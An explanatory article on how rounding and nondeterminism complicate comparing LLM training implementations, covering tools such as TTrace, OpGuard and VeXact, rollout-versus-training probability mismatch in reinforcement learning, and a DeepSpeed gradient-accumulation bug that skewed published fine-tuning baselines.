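Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. For example, 1.00012 becomes 1.0 in BF16 (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). Every addition rounds its result, so the order of addition can change the sum. BF16 can't represent 257, so $(256+1)+1$ gives 256, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258.

A GPU splits a long sum into parts and computes the parts in parallel. The split depends on the kernel (the small program that carries out the operation), on how many processors share the work, and sometimes on the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows a kernel in which the batch size determines how many parts a sum has, so the same request can give a different output when other requests in its batch change.

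Running the same code twice on the same batch can give different numbers if threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Such unordered additions are uncommon when current language models generate text, according to the same paper, but some kernels that compute gradients still use them.

Two libraries may also use different formulas for the same quantity. For example, one may compute $\log\sigma(z)$ as the logarithm of $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the other as $-\log(1+e^{-z})$. These are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their computed results differ.

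### Small differences at a threshold

Small rounding differences can become large when code compares a number with a threshold. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that correct programs can therefore produce completely different outputs. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* retells their example, in which three correct versions of a program compute a value from a sensor reading and compare it with a constant. The value is so close to the constant that rounding puts it below in two versions and above in the third, which then runs different code from the other two. If those two later reach another threshold, they may also split, and then there is no majority in a vote among the three correct programs.

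Rounding the values before the comparison doesn't solve this, because two close values can lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Allowing a tolerance $\delta$ only moves the threshold from $C$ to $C+\delta$. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no rule which each version applies on its own can always map close values to the same result, unless it maps every value to the same constant. For example, if any two neighboring whole numbers must give the same result, then 1 must give the same result as 2, 2 the same as 3, and so on, so all whole numbers must give the same result.

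PPO's clipping boundary is a threshold of this kind. For a token with an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, one program might compute a ratio of 1.1999 and another 1.2001, a difference of less than 0.0002 in log-probability. The token's loss is then $-1.1999$ in the first program and $-1.2$ in the second, which looks like rounding, but the gradient of that loss with respect to the token's log-probability is $-1.1999$ in the first and 0 in the second. Comparing gradients token by token would therefore show a complete disagreement between two correct programs, although one such token hardly affects the total gradient over thousands of tokens.

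Small numerical differences affect text generation more than loss computation, because one different token can change the rest of a response. A comparison of loss code should therefore run both implementations on the same stored responses.

Unlike the versions in an N-version system, the programs being tested need not run independently, so testers can copy one program's log-probabilities into the other before the clipping step. Both programs then compare the same values with the clipping boundary. Testers can also exclude tokens whose ratios lie within rounding error of the boundary. Brilliant and colleagues describe a similar remedy, in which each version flags its result when a comparison was too close to trust.

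### A limit based on measured noise

For any quantity subject to rounding, the tester needs a limit that correct programs stay within. Wen and colleagues derive theirs from measurements. For each component of the model, such as attention, they compute the relative difference

$$s=\frac{\lVert g-g_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert_2}{\lVert g_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert_2}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient from the framework under test, and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the gradient from the reference implementation, which is the model's own published code run in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU. They also measure two noise levels by computing $s$ between two identical runs of the framework, and between BF16 and 32-bit runs of the reference implementation. A component fails if its difference is more than four times the larger noise level. With noise levels of 0.2 and 1 percent, for example, the limit would be 4 percent.

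Checking each component separately makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the gradient of one component is 1 percent as long as the whole gradient, and a bug sets it to zero. Then $s$ is 1 percent over the whole model, well within the limit, but 100 percent for that component alone.

An error that changes a component's gradient by 3 percent would still pass. When a limit might be too loose, Wen and colleagues insert the suspected fault into a copy of the input and accept the check only if it catches the fault. A tester of preference-training code could do the same by deliberately dropping one response token from the mask and seeing whether the comparison fails.

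### TTrace: comparing a distributed run with a trusted one

TTrace, from researchers at New York University and Amazon, uses measured noise to check training that runs on many GPUs. It compares a run in the Megatron-LM framework with a run of the same model on one device, which the tester trusts. The GPUs hold the model's tensors (its arrays of numbers) in pieces and may number the layers differently, so the program first has to work out which numbers belong together. *TTrace* describes the procedure:

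1. Measure the noise. TTrace runs the trusted program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as the rounding error of the number format. The relative difference between the two runs sets a threshold for each tensor.
2. Match the tensors. The user specifies how the distributed program splits them. TTrace labels each tensor by iteration, batch, type and position in the full model. It then joins the pieces, checking for gaps and overlaps, and reports a conflict if copies that should be identical differ.
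3. Run both programs for one iteration from the same weights and data, recording layer outputs, gradients and updated weights.
4. Flag every tensor whose relative difference exceeds its threshold.
5. Find the faulty part. An early error spreads to later layers, so TTrace can give every module (a layer or part of one) the same artificial input in both programs. Correct modules then agree again, and the faulty one stands out.

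The thresholds are based on the assumption that a layer doesn't greatly amplify small changes in its input. The paper proves that this is likely for transformer layers with freshly initialized weights, in which case rounding error grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The proof doesn't cover the trained weights that preference training starts from, but the first step still measures the noise for whatever weights the tester uses.

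TTrace detected all 11 known silent errors reproduced from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, a related NVIDIA library, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. One known error selected the wrong word embeddings when several GPUs shared the embedding table. This error took 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to produce a 3 percent difference in the loss curve, but TTrace detected it in 54 seconds. Adding TTrace to Megatron-LM took fewer than ten lines of code.

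These bugs may have been easy to detect. In the two cases that the paper plots, the bug changed some tensors by about 100 times BF16's relative rounding error. That rounding error is under 1 percent, so the changes were tens of percent.

TTrace also assumes that the single-device program is right, because simpler code is less likely to contain mistakes. But in a preference-training library both runs would normally call the same loss function, so a wrong sign in it would appear in both. The comparison tests only whether spreading the work over many GPUs changes the computation, not whether the computation follows the objective. The single-device run also requires the model to fit on one device. Moving part of the model to CPU memory makes room, but the code that does this can also be wrong, as the DeepSpeed optimizer bug showed.

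### OpGuard: finding the first bit that differs

Any threshold lets sufficiently small errors through. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ByteDance uses to find where two runs stop matching bit for bit. In one of the paper's cases, a race condition (an error in which the result depends on the timing of parallel threads) corrupted a few numbers in a run on about a thousand GPUs. At step 3,081 the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001, and engineers searched for the cause for five days without finding it.

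OpGuard first removes benign differences where it can, by fixing the random seeds, the data order, the choice of library kernels and the order in which GPUs add their results. It doesn't control the timing of custom kernels, because their output shouldn't depend on timing. If the output does vary with timing, OpGuard treats the variation as a sign of an error.

OpGuard first runs a few trial iterations to identify operations that occur in both runs, such as layer normalization. During the full runs, it records a 32-bit fingerprint of the tensors entering and leaving each operation, because storing the tensors themselves would make training about 3,000 times slower. It then matches the two logs, allowing for operations that one program merged or ran in a different order, and reports the first matched pair whose fingerprints differ. It treats everything before that pair as identical, so an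 engineer can start looking there.

Zhou and colleagues report that the tool located the fault in all 20 production failures that engineers had escalated to it. When the race condition returned in a later run, diagnosis took 15 minutes. Of ten open-source issues, including some in DeepSpeed and Hugging Face's Transformers library, the tool traced eight to the precise operation.

Training took about 1.25 to 1.45 times as long with the tool in its usual mode and 1.8 to 1.95 times as long when it checked every operation. A new model or type of hardware typically produced 2 to 10 false alarms at first, each of which took an engineer two or three minutes to dismiss.

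Exact matching clearly helped OpGuard locate faults. With the controls on randomness and rounding switched off, it located only 10 of the 20 faults exactly at a tolerance of 0.00001, and only 7 at 0.001. TTrace flagged 11 of the same 20 faults. It missed errors that changed only a few numbers, because these fell below its thresholds. The test was somewhat unfavorable to TTrace, since only four of the faults could run on a single GPU and the researchers had to adapt TTrace for the rest.

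OpGuard's fingerprint can miss swapped rows and reversed signs, both of which matter in preference training. OpGuard combines all the 32-bit words of a tensor with exclusive or (XOR), so each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of words have a 1 in that position. The order of the words doesn't affect the result, so exchanging the chosen and rejected rows within a tensor would leave its fingerprint the same. Reversing a number's sign changes only its sign bit, so reversing every sign in a tensor with an even number of 32-bit entries also leaves the fingerprint the same. A flipped reward like the one in 2019 could therefore go unnoticed in the reward tensor itself, though it would normally show up once the weights had changed.

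OpGuard compares a run with another that should perform the same computation, and neither has to be known to be correct. In 9 of the 20 production cases, the comparison run was the same program run again. Rerunning a program can expose race conditions and faulty hardware, but not a wrong loss formula, which would give the same wrong result both times. Seven other cases used an earlier version or a changed setting. Only four compared separate training stacks, which is closest to comparing preference-training libraries. Two of those four differences came from where the programs rounded to BF16 and how their optimizers summed numbers. Both are arguably benign, though the paper counts them as failures.

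Two separately written preference-training libraries often won't match bit for bit even when both are correct, since computing $\log\sigma(z)$ in different ways can change the result slightly. So a tester needs a threshold for how far their losses and gradients may differ, and has to accept that the test will miss errors below it.

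## Two implementations inside every reinforcement learning run

Most reinforcement learning runs for language models already use two implementations of the same model, because the rollout engine and the training engine each compute the response tokens' probabilities with their own code. These probabilities should agree when the weights are the same, so logging the difference is a differential test at every training step, often with little extra computation.

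The test also bears on whether small differences matter, because researchers have removed this one and measured how training changed.

### The gap and its causes

For token $y_t$ of a response to prompt $x$, the gap is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi^{\mathrm{rollout}}_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where "old" means the weights that generated the response. A nonzero gap is called training-inference mismatch. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, give an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After the words "The problem states", the rollout engine's first choice was "that", while the training engine gave a probability of 56 percent to a colon and a line break. Such tokens are rare. In one of their GRPO runs the average gap was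 small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1, which means that one engine gave a token 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

Part of the gap comes from rounding, since the engines use different kernels and sometimes different number formats. Some teams knowingly widen it by storing the rollout engine's weights in 8 or 4 bits to speed up generation. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes roughly 70 percent of training time.

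The gaps are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny difference in the routing scores can change which experts the model picks. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probabilities of likely next tokens in two engines. They differed by more than 0.5 on 0.003 percent of entries in a dense model (one without experts) and on 9.87 percent in a mixture-of-experts model. In the mixture-of-experts model, the engines chose different experts in 3.7 of 24 layers on average. Routing can't be the whole cause, because even at positions where all the choices matched, the spread of the differences was three times that of the dense model. Different choices on earlier tokens may explain some of the rest.

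### Faults that look like rounding

The gap can also come from a real error. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide for its NeMo RL library, uses the gap as a correctness test. Engineers average $e^{|\delta_t|}$ over the sampled tokens, where 1 is a perfect match, and investigate anything above 1.05. One possible cause the guide lists is that updated weights never reach the rollout engine, in which case the gap can grow as training goes on. The guide also documents a caching fault in vLLM 0.14.0 that turned 2,047 of 2,048 log-probabilities into NaN.

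However, an average can hide rare large gaps. If 990 of 1,000 tokens match exactly and the other ten differ by 1, the result is 1.017, well within the limit.

*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes a harder diagnosis. When engineers moved the PipelineRL training system to a rewritten version of vLLM, reward and clipping rates no longer matched those of an earlier run. The new version was reporting probabilities from before temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens the distribution that the engine samples from. Correcting this brought the average probability ratio very close to 1, but training still differed. To match the old run, the engineers also had to turn off two new defaults, change how new weights reached the engine during generation, and compute the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic, as the training engine did. They recommend fixing such faults before adding any correction to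 the loss, because a correction can hide them by compensating for their effects.

Even a tiny gap can have a definite cause. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* traces an average ratio of 0.99996 before the first weight update to code that computed log-probabilities from 32-bit values and then stored those values in BF16. The ratio was consistently below 1, whereas unbiased rounding would put it on either side. Although the case involves a generative model other than a language model, it suggests checking the direction of a gap as well as its size.

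### VeXact: training without the gap

Zhong and colleagues built VeXact to find out whether the gap harms training. VeXact is a rollout engine for verl whose log-probabilities match those of PyTorch's FSDP bit for bit. Both engines use the same Hugging Face model code and the same kernels. The kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in a fixed order regardless of how many requests they process together.

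The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. A Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters trained on math problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the run stayed stable and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

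GRPO makes several updates per batch, so its code needs the old probability of each token for the ratio $w_t$. There are two ways to get it. In recomputation, the training engine calculates the old probability itself. In bypass, the code takes the one that the rollout engine reported. The researchers tried both on the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
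| vLLM, recomputation | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, bypass | Fell to about 0.4 and did not reach zero |

VeXact also remained more stable with two other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

This is strong evidence that the gap can ruin a run, but weaker evidence that rounding alone can, because switching from vLLM to VeXact replaces the whole engine. If vLLM had a wrong setting like the one the PipelineRL engineers found, the switch would have removed that too. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to numerical differences, which is plausible, but the reward curves can't distinguish those from a wrong setting.

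### Why the KL readings missed the onset

Engineers often watch an estimate of the KL divergence between the current policy and the old one. In the recomputation run, two common estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

The definition of the ratio explains much of this. The two versions of the ratio are related by

$$\log w_t^{\mathrm{bypass}}=\log w_t^{\mathrm{recomp}}+\delta_t$$

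In recomputation, the training engine supplies both the numerator and the denominator, so the gap between the engines doesn't affect the ratio. For a token with $\delta_t=0.1$ before the first update on a batch, recomputation gives a ratio $w$ of exactly 1, and both KL estimates, $-\log w$ and $(w-1)-\log w$, are zero. Bypass gives a ratio of 1.105 and estimates of −0.1 and 0.005. The KL readings rose in the bypass run. In recomputation, they measured how far training had moved the policy within the batch, not how much the engines disagreed.

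Averaging also hides part of the gap, because the estimate $-\log w$ can be positive or negative and tokens cancel out. Zhong and colleagues looked at $-(w_t-1)A_t$, the part of the loss that depends on the ratio, separately for tokens with positive and negative advantages. With vLLM, the values from recomputed ratios diverged according to the sign of the advantage, and the shift was larger for negative advantages. With VeXact, they matched the values from the rollout engine's probabilities. The gap was therefore biasing the updates in a consistent direction.

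A gap between the two engines' probabilities can bias the gradient. Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B, and the training engine gives each a probability of 0.5. Raising A's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by a small amount raises A's log-probability by half that amount and lowers B's by the same. If both tokens have an advantage of 1, neither should become more likely, and the average gradient is $0.5\times0.5-0.5\times0.5=0$. But if the rollout engine samples A 52 percent of the time, the average is $0.52\times0.5-0.48\times0.5=0.02$. Updates then push A's probability up slightly on average, even though A is no better than B, and a larger batch doesn't remove this bias.

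### The 17.3 percent of tokens that moved the wrong way

Bypass fails even though it divides by the probability the rollout engine gave the token when generating it. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which still comes from the training engine. An update can raise a token's probability in the training engine without raising it in the rollout engine, which produces the next batch of responses.

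One test recomputed the log-probabilities of earlier responses after each update to check whether tokens with a positive advantage had become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Over the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, the probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, and none did with VeXact.

The 17.3 percent figure counts every token equally, and many of the wrong moves may have been tiny, so it doesn't mean that the same share of the learning was wasted. The zero for VeXact is also surprising, because tokens share weights and an update that helps one can hurt another even in exact arithmetic. The result fits the explanation, but ten steps can't show that the wrong moves caused a collapse hundreds of steps later.

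### Corrections to the loss

Importance sampling leaves the gap in place and reweights each token by $e^{\delta_t}$, the training engine's probability divided by the rollout engine's. If the rollout engine samples a token with probability $q$ and the training engine gives it $p$, the token contributes in proportion to $q\cdot p/q=p$, as it should. But a token with $q=0.1$ and $p=0.6$ would get a weight of 6, and a few such weights can dominate a batch, so truncated importance sampling caps them. In *Rollout Correction*, a page of verl's documentation, Yingru Li gives a default cap of 2 and describes a mode that logs the gap without correcting it.

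Zhong and colleagues used VeXact to judge these corrections. Capping the weights and also dropping whole responses whose accumulated gap was too large came closest to matching the run without a gap. They took both thresholds from earlier work and argue that choosing them without such a run for comparison is largely guesswork.

Yu and colleagues found that a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. They measure the disagreement as $\varepsilon$, the difference between the log-odds that the two engines give a token, and show that

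$$e^{\delta_t}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, a token with $p=0.5$ gets a weight of 1.86 and one with $p=0.99$ gets 1.02. A cap of 2 therefore acts mostly on tokens the model is unsure about. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, lowers the cap as $p$ rises. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and averaged the scores on five math benchmarks:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
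|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Uncapped weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. A badly chosen correction can do more damage than the gap it is meant to fix. For example, with a fixed cap of 1.13, the first model's average fell to 8.9, far below its score before training.

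### Changes to the arithmetic

FP16, a 16-bit format with more precision and a smaller range than BF16, reduces rounding error. Qi and colleagues proposed it as a remedy in 2025 and reported that it eliminated the problem, but in Yu and colleagues' experiments it did only slightly better than no correction. Gu and colleagues got NaN gradients when they stored the main copy of the weights in FP16.

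Matching the formats may matter more than adding precision. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a test in which a small model earned more reward for shorter responses, a task it should learn within a few steps. It failed to learn with 32-bit arithmetic in the training engine and BF16 in vLLM. It succeeded when both used 32-bit arithmetic, when both used FP16, and when the training engine kept 32-bit weights but calculated in BF16. It also failed when both engines used BF16 throughout, even though the formats matched, probably because BF16 is too coarse for such small weight updates. Near 1, neighboring BF16 values are 0.008 apart, and the learning rate was 0.000001.

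Batch-invariant kernels remove one cause of the gap, but they only make an engine consistent with itself. In the PipelineRL migration, engineers tried them in a separate test and the mismatch remained. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan agreed exactly after their teams also checked every kernel call and used the same forward operations in both engines. The matched run reached a higher reward than one with mismatched kernels but took 2.4 times as long.

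### Rival accounts of the cause

Hugging Face blames "phantom clipping". When the ratio contains the rollout engine's probability, the gap can push a token's ratio past the clipping limit, which makes the token's gradient zero even though the policy hasn't changed. Phantom clipping can't explain all the failures Zhong and colleagues reported, because REINFORCE has no clipping and recomputation keeps the gap out of the ratio.

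Researchers also disagree about how serious the ordinary gap is. Gu and colleagues call it mild when both engines run at full precision, and say reweighting can often compensate for it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected Qwen3-30B-A3B ended slightly above its starting score, but the same model collapsed in Zhong and colleagues' REINFORCE run. The algorithms and training problems differed, so both results may be right for their own settings.

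Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the numerical gap $\delta_t$ from policy lag, which arises when the rollout engine keeps generating with old weights while training moves on. With 8-bit rollouts, the numerical gap stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. The lag grew a hundredfold, because each biased update enlarged the next lag. They compared importance sampling with score centering, which subtracts the average push that made token A rise in the example above. These are the test accuracies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model after 40 steps:

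| Correction | 8-bit rollouts | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling, cap of 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with up-to-date BF16 rollouts gave 46.5 percent. Centering was enough to correct the numerical gap but not the lag, so recommending one correction for all mismatch is risky. Someone who read only the VeXact results might do so, but those results came from runs without asynchronous generation.

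Li and colleagues' findings don't rule out the slow collapse that Zhong and colleagues saw. Their baseline was a vLLM run that already had an ordinary BF16 gap, and it lasted 40 steps with responses of at most 377 tokens. In the VeXact comparison, the mixture-of-experts run began to fail only after 280 steps, with much longer responses.

### Choosing a tolerance

A gap of 0.02 is about 1.02 on NVIDIA's scale, unless a few large gaps raise the average. That would be within the limit of 1.05, which NVIDIA intends for engines of equal precision. Yet Li and colleagues' model lost 20 percentage points when it was trained on the 8-bit rollouts without a correction. The size of a difference therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does. Justifying a tolerance requires training runs with and without the difference that are long enough for a slow failure to appear. A small model makes these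 runs practical, although a dense one may understate the gaps of a mixture-of-experts model.

The usual test only examines tokens that the rollout engine sampled, so it can miss a token that the engine wrongly never produces. For a stricter check, NVIDIA suggests also running the test on text sampled from the training engine. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when the rollout engine used old weights. Two of three runs of one method fell below their starting accuracy. The KL divergence on the rollout engine's text still looked normal because the policy had shifted toward tokens that the old weights rarely produced.

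### Errors that both engines leave untouched

The two engines duplicate only the code that turns tokens into probabilities. The rewards, advantages, loss, gradients and optimizer usually have only one implementation, so zero mismatch between the engines does not show that the loss follows the objective. If a refactor flipped the sign of the reward, as one did in 2019, every $\delta_t$ could still be zero while the policy learned the opposite of what people wanted.

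Exact agreement can weaken the test. VeXact gives both engines the same model code, so a mistake in that code, such as a wrong position encoding, would affect both equally and would not show up when their outputs are compared. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams plan a shared model definition because any small edit to one of two copies can bring the mismatch back. A team that adopts a shared definition loses an independent check on the model code, but it could train with the shared code and keep a separately written engine for occasional comparisons on stored responses.

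## Errors that comparison across libraries has exposed

Comparison with a second training library can test parts of the code, such as the loss and the optimizer, that the two engines in a reinforcement learning run leave untested. Such comparisons have exposed errors that went unfixed for more than a year and distorted the results of published papers.

### Earlier results from compilers and deep-learning libraries

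McKeeman's method had already worked well on later C compilers. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr applied it with Csmith, their newer generator of random C programs, and reported in 2011 that they had found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in three years. Some of these bugs were crashes, which a tester can notice without comparing compilers, but every compiler they tested also silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

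CRADLE (2019), by Hung Viet Pham and colleagues, ran the same models on three deep-learning libraries, TensorFlow, Theano and CNTK, and found 12 bugs and 104 distinct inconsistencies. The models were already trained, so CRADLE did not test the code that computes gradients or updates weights.

### The same fine-tuning in two libraries

Limozin and colleagues compared training itself, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate written answers and usually comes before preference training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 math problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then averaged its scores on five math benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

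The model scored 48.3 when trained in OpenRLHF and 53.8 when trained in verl. Each score is the mean of three runs with different seeds, and the standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.1, so random variation can't plausibly explain the 5.5-point gap.

They traced the gap to two errors. DeepSpeed, the training engine that OpenRLHF runs on, had one error, and OpenRLHF itself averaged the micro-batch means instead of averaging over all tokens.

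### How DeepSpeed lost part of the gradient

Adam stores two running averages for every weight, which takes a lot of GPU memory, so DeepSpeed can offload the optimizer's data to CPU memory. With gradient accumulation, it also keeps the running sum of gradients between micro-batches in a CPU buffer.

Two functions manage this buffer. `accumulate_gradients()` adds the buffer's contents to the newest gradient on the GPU, and `copy_gradients_to_cpu()` saves the result back to the buffer. The counter `micro_step_id` is 0 for the first micro-batch of each update. The faulty code had this structure:

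```
if micro_step_id > 0:
    accumulate_gradients()
else:
    copy_gradients_to_cpu()
```

On the first micro-batch, the code takes the `else` branch and saves the gradient, as it should. On every later one, it adds the buffer to the new gradient but never saves the sum. The repair moves the last line out of the `else` branch, so the code saves after every micro-batch:

```
if micro_step_id > 0:
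    accumulate_gradients()
copy_gradients_to_cpu()
```

Suppose four micro-batches give a certain weight gradients of 3, 5, 4 and 2:

| `micro_step_id` | New gradient | GPU sum, faulty | CPU buffer, faulty | GPU sum, repaired | CPU buffer, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 14 |

After the last micro-batch, the code passes the sum on the GPU to the optimizer. The faulty version passes 5 and the repaired version 14.

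Limozin and colleagues say in their abstract that DeepSpeed dropped the intermediate micro-batches, but in a later section they say that only the first reached the optimizer. The repaired code in DeepSpeed's documentation supports the abstract. It takes the final gradient from the GPU, where the last micro-batch's gradient has just been added to the buffer. If the faulty version did the same, it used the gradients from the first and last micro-batches and lost those in between.

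The distinction matters for testing because a test that split its batch into only two micro-batches would have passed, since there are none between the first and the last. With a batch of 64 examples on four GPUs and one example per micro-batch, each GPU processes 16 micro-batches, and the faulty code would have ignored 14 of them.

The smaller sum probably did little harm by itself, since Adam largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. Using only a fraction of the examples in each update probably did more harm, because it makes the direction of the update noisier.

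### A repair that introduced an error

The faulty lines came from a September 2024 change to DeepSpeed, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*. According to its description, the counter had been starting at the wrong value. With four micro-batches, it ran from 1 to 4 during the first update and from 0 to 3 afterwards. The change corrected the counter but introduced the new error when it rewrote the condition for saving gradients.

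The error affected ZeRO stages 1 and 2, two DeepSpeed modes that divide the optimizer's data among GPUs, when users combined them with offloading and gradient accumulation. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which describes the 2026 repair, notes that someone commenting on the 2024 change had also pointed out the problem, so comparison was not the only way to find it. The comparison added a measurement of the damage, which may have made the problem harder to overlook.

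DeepSpeed's maintainers merged the fix, and the release notes list it under version 0.19.0. Anyone who trains with an older version and the affected settings still has the error. verl's maintainers corrected its averaging in November 2025. When Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper in April 2026, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory had not been corrected, but the researchers had submitted a correction to OpenRLHF.

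### What each error did to the training curves

To separate the two errors, Limozin and colleagues repaired them one at a time and compared each version with verl:

| Training code | Average score | Training loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both errors | 48.3 ± 0.8 | Wrong level, too variable | Too low |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 ± 0.9 | Wrong level, steady | Too low |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 ± 0.4 | Right level, too variable | Matches verl |
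| Both repaired | 54.0 ± 0.2 | Matches verl | Matches verl |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 | | |

The optimizer error was clearly visible in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), but the averaging error did not affect it, so a tester who compared only gradient norms would have missed the averaging error. Both errors were visible in the training loss, because one shifted its level and the other made it fluctuate.

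Benchmark scores did not reliably reveal the averaging error. Fixing it raised the average score by 0.8 points when the optimizer error was still present and by 0.6 points when the optimizer error had been fixed. With three runs per version, gains of that size could be chance. Fixing the optimizer error alone brought OpenRLHF within 0.4 points of verl, so someone trying only to match verl's score could have stopped there and left the averaging error in the code.

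The researchers used one machine with four GPUs for these runs instead of their usual four machines, because the number of machines affects the reported gradient norm. Comparing runs on different numbers of machines would have introduced a difference unrelated to either error.

The optimizer error could have been found using OpenRLHF alone, by comparing runs with and without offloading, because the gradient norm was right when the optimizer stayed on the GPU. That comparison would not have exposed the averaging error, which was present in both cases. Finding that error required comparing OpenRLHF with a version of verl from after verl's own correction.

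### Published comparisons that no longer hold

Other researchers had used the faulty code to produce baselines for evaluating new "mixed-policy" methods, which learn from written solutions and the model's own attempts in a single stage. Their papers reported that these methods outperformed the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The optimizer error could therefore lower the fine-tuning baseline without affecting the new method. Limozin and colleagues examined five such methods, all trained on the same problems:

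| Method | Average on six math benchmarks | Fine-tuning baseline |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | Trained in OpenRLHF with the offloaded optimizer |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 (rerun) | Trained in LLaMA-Factory, exact settings unpublished |
| SRFT | 53.2 | Learning rate a tenth of that used for LUFFY |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | Taken from the LUFFY paper |
| HPT | 52.7 | Settings not described |
| Corrected fine-tuning | 52.2 | |
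| Corrected fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | |

With the errors corrected, the usual sequence beat the best of the five mixed-policy methods by 3.8 points. It still led, scoring 55.6, with a higher learning rate and only 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 43.7 on five math benchmarks, against 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method. However, three of the five mixed-policy results came from the original papers, which used a different chat template.

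The evidence is strongest for LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, whose baselines came from the affected code. Limozin and colleagues assume the ReLIFT and HPT baselines had the same fault, because neither paper gives enough detail to check. SRFT's baseline was weak mainly because of its low learning rate. With better settings, SRFT's advantage over fine-tuning alone shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1 on the benchmarks the researchers tested.

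OpenRLHF gained 5.7 points when the researchers repaired both errors, and this gain is the measure of the errors' effect. The 3.8-point margin does not isolate that effect because it includes a stage of reinforcement learning, whose settings may have been better than those in the earlier papers. SRFT still scored higher than the corrected sequence on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, averaging 62.5 against 59.9.

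The errors may also have misled researchers about what Llama-3.1-8B can do. Earlier researchers reported that the model couldn't follow the full system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each problem), so they gave it a shorter one. After correct fine-tuning, the model followed the full prompt without difficulty. Limozin and colleagues suspect that poor training caused the earlier failures, though they did not test this separately.

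### Related errors and a cheaper test

DeepSpeed 0.19.0 fixed two other errors that lost gradients. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes code that added the last micro-batch's gradient after the GPUs had averaged their results, so each GPU's result left out the other GPUs' last micro-batches. By the formula given there, 8 GPUs with 4 micro-batches each would lose about 22 percent of the gradient in each update.

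DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* concerns the same offloading code as the error Limozin and colleagues found. If a program computed gradients several times before an update without using DeepSpeed's gradient accumulation setting, only the last gradient reached the optimizer.

The developer who fixed this error tested the fix with a three-layer network on two GPUs, computing gradients four times per update, and compared the weights with those from a run without offloading. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest difference was 0.002 before the fix and 0.000000007 after it. The learning rate was 0.001, so one would expect a difference of 0.002 where the two gradients had opposite signs.

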